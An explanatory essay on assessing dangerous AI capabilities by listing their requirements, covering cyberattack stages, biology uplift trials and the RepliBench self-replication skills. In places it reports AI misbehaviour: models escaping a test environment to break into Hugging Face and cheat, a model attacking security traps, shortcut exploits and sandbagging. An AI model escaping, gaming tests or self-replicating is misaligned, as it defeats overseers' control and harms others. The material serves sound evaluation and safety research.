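# Breaking dangerous AI capabilities into their requirements, and what a partial halt shows about progress

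## What it means to break a dangerous capability into requirements

A dangerous capability is the ability to cause large-scale harm, for example by building a nuclear weapon or shutting down the computers that run a hospital. It nearly always requires several things at once, which differ considerably in how hard they are to get and how much of them an outsider can see. Analysts therefore tend to judge how close a government, criminal group or AI system is to a capability by listing its requirements and assessing each one. Governments have long studied foreign nuclear programs this way, and companies that build AI models now do something similar when they test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

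An attacker who wants to disrupt a company's computer network with the help of an AI model must get into the network, move from the first machine to the machines that matter, and cause damage there. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists these steps separately as initial access, lateral movement and impact, which covers attempts to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy" systems and data. Failure at any one step stops the attack. A model that writes excellent destructive code is of little use to an attacker who cannot get in, or who gets into one employee's laptop but cannot reach other machines.

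Each of these abilities is a *requirement*, something that must be in place before the capability exists. These are all skills, but a requirement can also be a material, an amount of computing power or a finished piece of work. A *requirement set* is one complete combination of requirements that is enough for the capability, and a capability may have several. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, then chose seven typical patterns of attack. One is denial of service, in which the attacker typically swamps a target with traffic from outside and never has to get in. An assessor who has shown that an attacker cannot get in has therefore ruled out only the route to disruption that requires getting in.

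Requirements are rarely equally hard. A *bottleneck* is a requirement so hard for a given actor that it holds back everything else. Rodriguez and colleagues use the word for a stage of an attack that presents "significant hurdles for the attacker". They looked for bottlenecks by estimating how much time, effort and knowledge each stage has traditionally required, using records of real break-ins and a survey of experts. They concede that these estimates are subjective and depend on context. The bottleneck also depends on the actor. A government hacking unit full of specialists may find breaking in routine and worry mostly about staying unnoticed, while a beginner is stuck at the first step. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a bottleneck can occur at any stage of an attack.

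The *pacing requirement* is the one that the actor will meet last, and it sets the finishing date. It is easy to assume that this must be the bottleneck. Suppose, though, that a small criminal group finds getting in by far the hardest part and needs four months of skilled work for it. Moving around inside takes another two weeks. The damage needs a program that one member could write without much trouble, but he has a day job and will not finish until the end of the sixth month. The bottleneck is getting in, since most groups like this one would fail at it. The pacing requirement is the easy program. If an AI model cut the work of getting in from four months to one, this group would still attack at the end of month six, although many other groups might now be able to try. A bottleneck mostly bears on whether an actor will succeed at all, and a pacing requirement on when. (The example assumes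 that the two jobs go on side by side. Where one has to wait for the other, a delay in the first passes on to the second, and the sum comes out differently.)

### The model, its user and the program behind it

When people say that an AI "has" a dangerous capability, they may mean that a model can do something itself, that a person can do something with the model's help, or that a developer's program has reached a certain stage. Evidence about one of these claims does not settle the others.

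The simplest case is a test of the model alone. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken, 50 hacking exercises, each aimed at one or more bottlenecks. It solved 11 of them (22%), but its success rate varied widely by type of exercise. It was 40% for avoiding detection and about 6% for exploiting flaws in software. The researchers suggest that the model may have done better at avoiding detection because those exercises depended less on long runs of faultless commands. If so, part of the difference comes from the form of the exercises. Even so, the separate rates are much more useful than the total for learning which step of an attack the model could help with.

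The usual measure of what a person can do with the model is *uplift*, meaning how much the AI system improves an actor's chance of success over the tools the actor already had. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report collects the thresholds at which its member companies would take extra precautions. Most of them concern either help for people with little expertise or attacks that an AI system runs from start to finish by itself. Amazon's threshold is of the first kind, and a model meets it by giving "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person beyond what public research and tools provide. An automated system meets Meta's first cyber threshold if it can break into a well-protected, corporate-sized network with no person involved.

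A model could easily cross one of these lines and not the other. A model that tends to lose track halfway through a long task will fail a test of unaided attack, but it may still be very useful to an operator who corrects it every hour. A model can also do well in a test and then be less helpful in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Its summary on biological and chemical weapons helps explain why. AI systems can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but it remains difficult to judge how much the need for physical materials still holds people back. Testing a model can show how good its instructions are, but not whether the person using it can get the materials.

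The companies have not agreed on how much uplift is too much, either. They set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what those words cover.

A *program* is the organised effort of a state or company to acquire a capability. Its progress depends on what the people running it have assembled and what they intend to do with it. In *Understanding the NIE*, a commentary on American intelligence about Iran, Squassoni (2007) treats the distinction between capabilities and intentions as basic to any threat assessment. Japan, in her example, has the people, expertise and materials for a nuclear weapon but does not intend to build one. Libya intended to build one but made no progress until the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan gave it significant help.

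In AI, people can easily overlook the difference between a development program and its products. A company in the middle of training its next model may have nothing finished that outsiders can test, so tests of the models already on sale will lag behind the work. Halting all training changes the program, but the company keeps every model it has finished, and users can still do everything with those models that they could before.

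### The inputs to an AI program

One item on the attacker's list of requirements is a capable model, and the developer's list covers what it takes to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data, specialised labour and large amounts of computing power as requirements for building a leading system, and puts the cost of acquiring them from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Computing power here means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that keep them running.

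Methods should be listed as a separate requirement, alongside computing power, data and people. The term here means only the techniques a developer uses to turn the other inputs into a better model.

 

Until about the start of 2025, most AI progress came from making models larger and using more data and computing power in their initial training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after this training and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer.

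A model is a large network of connections whose strengths, called weights, determine how it behaves. Two kinds of training matter most for what follows. In the first, *pretraining*, a developer has the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and software adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This gives the model its broad knowledge of language and the world.

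In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a software bug, and a person or an automatic check scores the attempts. Software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally do this after pretraining, and it does much to turn a text predictor into a system that can complete long tasks.

For any single model, then, reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. But a large company works on several models at once, and can pretrain the next one while it runs reinforcement learning on the current one. If it stops reinforcement learning, it can still pretrain models, collect data and test new methods in small experiments, and data centre construction can continue. This is a *partial halt*, in which work on some requirements stops while work on others continues.

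### Where the approach comes from

The best-known division of this kind comes from nuclear assessment. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Iran* (2009), committee staff name "three components for a nuclear weapon": fissile material, warhead design and a delivery system. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. The warhead design is the plan for a device that sets off the reaction, and the delivery system, often a missile, carries the device to its target. Analysts call the work of turning the material into a usable weapon "weaponization".

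Obtaining fissile material is "widely regarded as the most difficult task" in building a nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). But the hardest requirement isn't necessarily the last to be met. Squassoni also calls fissile material the biggest technical hurdle, and adds that analysts generally assume weaponization can follow within six months of getting it. Iran had spent years building up its ability to enrich uranium when Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2009. He estimated that Iran would need only several weeks to turn its existing stockpile into weapons-grade material, and at least six months more to make a weapon.

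Making the weapon deliverable could take longer still. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2012) quotes Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, as saying in January 2012 that Iran would need "about a year" to produce a weapon and "possibly another one to two years" to fit it to a delivery vehicle. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought the weapon itself would take longer. Because Panetta had estimated the stages separately, it was clear that the two men disagreed about the time needed to build the weapon. American estimates still treat producing the material and completing the remaining work on a weapon as separate stages (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

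It matters a great deal which components a speaker includes. In 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", but a footnote excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium from that term. Treverton (2013) reproduces the footnote in *CIA Support to Policymakers*.

Computer security has its own version, the *kill chain*, which is the sequence of steps an attacker must take. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's model, which Rodriguez and colleagues adapted for AI, has seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. Unlike the parts of a nuclear weapons program, these stages mostly happen in order, which matters for judging halts. A failed stage blocks the later ones, whereas missile engineers can keep working when uranium production stops.

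AI developers have adopted both the practice of breaking a capability into requirements and the vocabulary that goes with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) lists "bottleneck assessments" among the common kinds of AI test. Experts first identify a skill whose absence keeps people from causing severe harm, such as practical laboratory skill for a novice attempting a biological weapon. Testers then check whether a model could make up for that missing skill. If it could not, the developer may treat that as evidence of low risk. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the experts' list, and the Forum itself warns that a model may fail a test on one bottleneck and still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

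An assessor who takes this approach has to draw up the list with care, since it may be missing some requirements and there may be ways around others, and then test the requirements on it. The assessor also has to work out what a halt in work on one requirement shows about the rest of the program and when the program will finish.

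## Drawing up the list of requirements

If an assessor leaves a requirement off the list, nobody will test it. If the list includes something the attacker doesn't need, the assessor may find it missing and wrongly conclude that the attack is impossible. Working in a fixed order helps prevent both mistakes. The first step is to establish whose capability is in question and what harm it would do.

### The harm, the actor and the starting point

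*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's path to causing harm as a ladder leading to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, equipment, skills and staff. Most actors already have some of these. A state with a civilian nuclear industry, for example, has scientists and facilities, so an AI model that helps its engineers may supply one of the last rungs. The same model barely helps an amateur because he has no centrifuges.

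"Can AI help people attack hospitals?" is therefore too vague to list requirements for. An assessor could instead ask whether four criminals, two of them programmers but none with any experience of breaking into networks, could shut down a regional hospital's computers for a day within the next year. Including the two programmers helps the assessor work out what the group still lacks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises companies to write scenarios that name the actor, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact.

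One scenario rarely covers a whole field. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. They take the actors from a five-grade scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, the targets from government lists of critical sectors such as health care and transport, and the types of attack mostly from the Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez and colleagues. That produces 560 combinations, far too many to study, so they drop the unrealistic ones (amateurs seldom attack well-guarded military networks) and favour those that are common in past records. They also check that the remaining scenarios cover the ways AI might matter, whether by adding skill, increasing the number of attacks or making something new possible.

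### Steps, alternatives and requirement sets

To write the steps, Murray and colleagues work backwards from the harm, much as engineers do in *fault tree analysis*, which starts with a failure and traces the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. For the hospital, this gives the three steps from MITRE's catalogue in reverse order: running damaging software, reaching the machines that matter and getting into the network. Working backwards tends to keep the list short, since each new entry has to be necessary for the previous one to happen.

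Some of these steps are all required, while others are alternatives. Murray and colleagues use three kinds of link to show this. An AND link means that every step below it has to succeed. For example, the attacker must both get in and run the software. An OR link means that one success is enough and the attacker can try several options, such as deceiving an employee and also looking for a flaw in the hospital's software. A CHOICE link joins options that rule each other out, so two options give the attacker only one chance instead of the two that OR would give. For example, an attacker who wants to take data out of a building could send it over the network or have an insider carry it out, but using one method may expose the other.

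For the hospital, the list might then read:

(deceive an employee OR exploit a software flaw OR buy access from someone who already has it) AND reach the important machines AND run damaging software

Multiplying this out gives three requirement sets, one for each way in. If a day of denial of service also counts as shutting the hospital's computers down, there is a fourth set, which has no requirements in common with the other three. Whether it counts depends on how the assessor defined the harm at the start.

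Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains that attackers can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities, and that an AI system poses the risk if it meets any one of them. (Irregular is a security-testing company that, as Pattern Labs, supplied the test challenges for Rodriguez and colleagues.) Ruling a capability out is therefore much harder than establishing it, because the assessor needs only one complete set to show that the criminals can shut the hospital down, but must find something missing from every set to show that they cannot. A requirement that several sets share can make this easier. If the group has no way of reaching the important machines, all three break-in sets fail, however it got in.

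Irregular treats each set as a collection of *minimum* requirements, so a modest improvement can matter a great deal if it meets a requirement that was missing. Its example is an AI system that attacks large corporate networks with no human help. A system that can only write deceptive emails to chosen employees is irrelevant to that threat. If it gains even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines, the risk changes "dramatically", whereas writing better emails would change it very little.

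### How finely to split a step

"Get into the network" is a large step, and an expert may want to break it up before judging how likely it is. Murray and colleagues keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate each part and the list separates the different ways AI could affect it. They also ran a small check on whether experts can judge steps of this size. Before sending a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, they falsified three and invented reasons to match, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is presumably easier than producing a good estimate from nothing.

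Smaller steps are easier to test and show more clearly where AI helps, but splitting further has drawbacks. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers could get into a network draws on everything he knows, including routes he would not think to name. If the assessor asks about five named routes instead, the estimate leaves out the unnamed ones. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, and then their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody could carry out. The estimates also take time. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to put numbers on a single scenario.

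They therefore leave a step whole when splitting it into parts would introduce more error than it removes. This typically happens when records show how often a step succeeds but not how. If good figures exist for how often criminals get into hospitals, an assessor should probably use them rather than guess the rate for each way in.

Their other rules mostly keep things off the list. They avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path, since later entries would then depend on that outcome. (Writing a separate scenario for each path is one way around this.) They also avoid listing the same obstacle twice. If "deceive an employee" already includes getting a message past the hospital's email filter, a separate entry for the filter would count that difficulty twice and make the attack look harder than it is.

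They also leave out "nice to haves", which would help the attacker but aren't necessary for the attack to succeed. Staying hidden for months is a requirement for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email, but it is probably only helpful for the hospital criminals, who need just one day of disruption. AI assistance that is only helpful can still be dangerous, because it may let more people attack or the same people attack more often. Murray and colleagues account for this by estimating the numbers of attackers and attempts separately, so the list of steps contains only what an attack needs.

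### Google DeepMind's list for cyberattacks

The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues takes this approach from a list through to test results. They used their records of attempts to use AI in attacks, along with other incident data, to choose seven attack patterns that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The patterns are denial of service, deceptive messages, malicious software such as ransomware, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The patterns overlap, so they don't provide seven separate sets of requirements. For instance, one of the examples given for deceptive messages is a ransomware attack.

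To find the bottlenecks, the researchers first listed candidates using stage-by-stage reconstructions of real break-ins from the files of Mandiant, Google's security-response business. They then asked ten of Google's attack specialists to estimate the cost of thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each specialist took two attacks and estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI tools. A second specialist then reviewed or discussed the figures. The researchers converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

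| Stage of the attack | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Preparing the malicious software | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivering it | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3.2% |
| Controlling it from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Achieving the final aim | 5 | 17.6% |

Preparation stands out, and it is also the stage where one would expect a model that writes code to help. The rest of the ranking is less reliable. The average cost of the last stage is $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 without the 2020 espionage campaign that went through the software company SolarWinds. With only thirteen attacks, chosen because they were so damaging, one unusual operation can change which requirement looks expensive.

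The experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both warm-up exercises, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It was limited to 30 commands on each. It solved 30% of the challenges in developing malicious software and 11% of those in gathering information. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability. They also argued that other tests had focused too much on exploiting flaws and had neglected scouting, hiding and keeping access. This gap is easy to see when you compare the results with a list of attack stages.

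That result is from early 2025 and is now out of date. On the same 12 hard challenges, Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The testers ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the score shows what the model can sometimes do but gives little indication of how reliably it can do it. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, though the company's experts thought it could probably have solved both properly.

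Google had expected the old set to become too easy for models, so it had commissioned 13 harder challenges that together cover all seven attack patterns. Each is an *end-to-end test*, which covers the whole chain of steps in one run. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. By then a model could do nearly every difficult exercise on the list separately, but it still failed when it had to combine several.

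Other evidence suggests that this gap has since narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2025 models began to complete some expert-level tasks, the kind that typically require ten years' experience of a person. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models carried out most of an attack chain, using a previously unknown flaw, gaining wider permissions and moving from system to system to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test.

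Scores on single skills have continued to rise too. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a comparison in which its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym and 88.2% on another, SEC-bench Pro. These scores can't be compared directly with the 22% of early 2025 because neither benchmark is the set of 50 challenges. However, Google's own conclusions have become more cautious. The company found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical levels. For the Argon model, the blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety summary showed that the company could no longer rule out various thresholds.

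### Where lists go wrong

An assessor can follow every rule above and still miss a route. The standard statistical remedy is a "leak" term, a small allowance for success by a route that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero to keep the first version simple, and admit that they have not included every route. Their calculation therefore allows no chance of success by an unlisted route. An assessor who describes the routes in words instead of numbers can at least add an open entry for "some other way in".

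Paths can also be left out earlier, when the assessor chooses scenarios. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection leans towards attacks that have been common in the past. Experts had suggested stranger combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles, but in December 2025 Murray and colleagues judged that novel scenarios would make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. The Hugging Face break-in came about seven months later, and the attackers were AI models pursuing a goal that their operators had not intended. One incident does not prove that such cases make up much of the total risk, but an assessor who took every actor from a scale running from hobbyists to states would have missed this scenario, because the scale does not include AI models acting this way.

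A list of requirements can also become outdated, because AI can change the method and make a step unnecessary. A list for designing a working virus genome might once have included an expert who understands in detail why a particular design should work. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers had AI models propose thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built and tested nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked. The researchers didn't know which designs were good, so they tried a great many. This is a case of *substitution*, making up for a missing input with more of another. The project still needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work. The old list would therefore have overstated the need for design knowledge and been about right on the rest, though it might have understated the need for the capacity to build and test hundreds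 of candidates.

A related problem arises when assessors copy the list from human attackers, because AI models find different things difficult. The seven stages describe how people attack, and the cost estimates assume a salaried person does the work. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it mistyped a command in a long sequence, or because it kept trying small variations of an idea that did not work. No human expert would list "type thirty commands without a slip" as a requirement for an attack. The stages also leave out the ability to carry a plan from one stage to the next, which hardly needs stating for a skilled person. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that this was one of the main things an AI system working alone still lacked in late 2025.

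Some knowledge stays off lists because people find it hard to write down. Laboratory skill is the usual example. A trained biologist knows what a healthy culture looks like and how firmly to handle it, but may not think of either as knowledge. Written protocols leave much of this out, and so do tests made up of written questions. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-step task. The two studies measured different tasks, and a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect. But an assessor whose list stopped at "has a workable protocol" would have found the first result alarming and had nowhere to record the second.

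The definition of the capability, which heads the list, can mislead readers more than any missing step. Google DeepMind has an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, meant to signal that a model may be nearing the company's critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it. Google then revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm, and under the new version the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had done significantly better than its predecessor on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google can reasonably argue for the change, since answering written questions well is still some way from producing a weapon. But anyone who compared only the two threshold results would think the newer model knew less.

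The revised definition also counts help only to actors with low or medium resources, a limit that matters more for what goes on the list. It therefore excludes even substantial help to a well-equipped laboratory, although CSIS thinks AI may add to the existing capabilities of such laboratories and of skilled insiders. The footnote in the 2007 estimate on Iran contained a similar exclusion. An assessor may have good reasons for excluding some actors and activities, but should state next to the definition which ones it leaves out, and should not report their absence from the list as a finding about them.

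## Testing one requirement at a time

An assessor with a list of requirements can test which ones an AI model meets, or helps a person meet. The tests differ greatly in how much work they take. Developers can run sets of written questions on a new model within days, while one laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year. The tests also differ in what a developer can fairly conclude from the results.

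### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum groups the tests its members use into three kinds. In a *relative capability assessment*, testers run a new model and an older one they have already assessed on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, mostly marked automatically. The developer can call the new model acceptably safe if it is broadly weaker than a model that needed no safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that needed safeguards and it is given the same ones. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to work out how much skill an attack takes. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. The comparison also gets less reliable as models approach a dangerous level, because a small rise in scores could then matter a great deal. And a model may gain a new way of helping in a laboratory while its general scores stay below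 those of the leading models.

A *bottleneck assessment* checks whether the model can supply a skill that experts think attackers lack. It can involve written questions, exercises in which specialists play the attacker, or small trials with volunteers, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Testers often compare a novice using the model with a human expert. If the novice does much worse, they treat the bottleneck as still in place. This assumes that people well below expert level could not cause severe harm. The Forum also warns about testing one model at a time, since an attacker could take ideas from one model and practical details from another.

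In a *threat simulation assessment*, people or models attempt a large part of an attack in a safe imitation of it, often alongside a comparison group that has no AI model. The result doesn't depend on whether experts picked the right bottleneck, and it gives at least a rough estimate of the model's effect. However, testers have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous steps, and they provide things a real attacker would have to find, such as a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal. Because these simulations are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to judge the risk from current models, instead of before every release.

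A developer typically begins with the comparison, which takes few resources, and moves on to the other two if a model looks close to a threshold. In practice, bottleneck assessments and simulations often overlap.

### The skills needed for self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers across the internet without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not test this by letting a model try it. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers the separate skills that a model would need, which fall into four groups:

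- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- copying the model's own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them
- setting up a copy on new computers
- keeping that copy running for a long time.

The benchmark has 86 tasks. Where possible, the testers replace outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers with simulated ones. AISI first ran the benchmark on five leading models and found that they succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication. For example, they could rent computers from cloud providers but had trouble with the identity checks that companies run on new customers.

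Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy elsewhere and keep it running. AISI cautions that the skills are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". A simulated payment company, for example, presumably doesn't investigate suspicious new accounts.

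AISI infers that a model that fails any task on the list probably cannot replicate by itself. This inference depends on the list being right. AISI does not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate in the real world.

The 60% average is therefore less useful than knowing which tasks account for the failures. If nearly all the failures come from keeping a copy running, that one requirement still blocks the whole capability. If they are spread evenly, a model might sometimes get through every stage. The 2025 results look more like the first case, although models have improved a great deal since.

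### A laboratory trial with novices

The trial of 153 people that CSIS described is the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind products such as ChatGPT.) One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked four hours a day on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in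 the laboratory work itself. The staff who marked the results did not know who was in which group.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed. This shows no apparent difference from using AI, but nine successes are very few to base a comparison on. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, and even the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. The researchers calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

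The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed some of them. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a modest handicap, made no difference or helped a good deal. The team also devised this calculation after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. Still, for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group got that far. Overall, mid-2025 models seem to have helped novices a little, mostly in starting tasks and getting further through them, and probably did not triple their success on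 a typical task.

A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than many people had concluded from the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One of the tasks began with choosing the right materials and method, which required no manual skill. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main difficulty. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method when they made their last attempt. Of those 29, 41%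 succeeded, about double the 21% that the original count implies.

Some of the failures therefore came from bad advice, which a better model can correct. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. But it included no new laboratory participants, so it cannot show how much better novices would do with those models. The 41% may also be too high an estimate for people who chose badly at the first step, because they might also have been clumsier at the next one.

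No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published yet. The newer evidence is from computer work, where the effect is much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had worked without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests, based on the two studies, that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the studies used different problems and people, so the ratio of 4.16 to 1.4 doesn't measure the gap.

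AISI is more worried about what novices can do. Its internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Whether they succeeded because of AI depends on how similar people would have done without it. In the Hong trial, some people in the internet group also succeeded.

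### What a failed test supports

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the model lacks the skill. But the same score can also occur because the testers failed to bring the skill out, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.

A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets no marks, like one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore often test a special version with fewer safety restrictions, since an attacker might find a way around them. The Frontier Model Forum also advises them to give the model suitable tools, try many ways of phrasing a task and sometimes train it further on the skill in question. How far they should go depends on the attacker in the scenario. A state could spend months on such work, while an amateur would probably use only the tricks he can find online. Testers should also look at why the model failed,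 because a broken tool or a badly worded instruction is easy to fix, and a failure caused by either is hardly evidence of safety.

When people use the model, their skill also affects the score. On a set of difficult virology questions, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times. The latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of that gap may exist because the models were newer, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although a picture may well be the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and took part in the trial, points out that such a trial measures the combined ability of a model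 and its users. The same model could therefore become more dangerous if people get better at using AI.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is harder to detect. A model that recognises a test might underperform, for instance because a high score would lead to restrictions on it. In April 2025 the Forum did not yet consider unprompted sandbagging a significant risk, though it expected future models to become better at recognising tests. That judgement is now old, and developers should recheck it with each new generation of models. They can compare a model's answers across related tests, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. A score far below what the model's general ability would predict is also a warning sign that either the test is faulty or the model is sandbagging.

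The same doubt affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with traps that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach these targets in 56% of the tests, while the newer Astra never did (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). How much of this improvement carries over to real work depends on whether Astra took the traps for real opportunities.

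A failed test therefore shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much effort, could not get the model to do the task. The result is more informative when the testers worked harder than the attacker in the scenario would and tested the model with its safety restrictions removed. It becomes less reliable over time because people often find better ways of using a model within months of its release, so the Forum recommends leaving a safety margin or treating the result as valid for a limited period.

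### What a passed test supports

A success is usually easier to interpret than a failure, because a model that has done something can do it, at least sometimes. The main exceptions are when a model repeats answers from its training data or finds a shortcut that gets credit without doing the work. Gemini 3 Pro found such shortcuts on two of Google DeepMind's hard challenges.

OpenAI faced the first of these problems when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known security flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen material from the benchmark, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on the problems, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised from a published answer.

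Even an honest pass applies only to the skill and conditions tested. Participants in the laboratory trial did the tasks separately, with equipment and materials that the organisers supplied, so completing them all would not have shown that a participant could carry out the whole project alone. If participants had done better with AI, that would be evidence of uplift on those tasks only.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, and testers can then no longer use it for a relative assessment. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the successor may be slightly better or vastly better, and the testers have no questions left that could show which.

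A bottleneck assessment becomes inconclusive once models score well on it. As long as models did worse than human experts, developers could use a low score to argue that a risk was small. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. According to METR, saturated benchmarks could no longer be used to clearly rule out a risk. High scores don't clearly establish the risk either, because answering questions is only one of the requirements.

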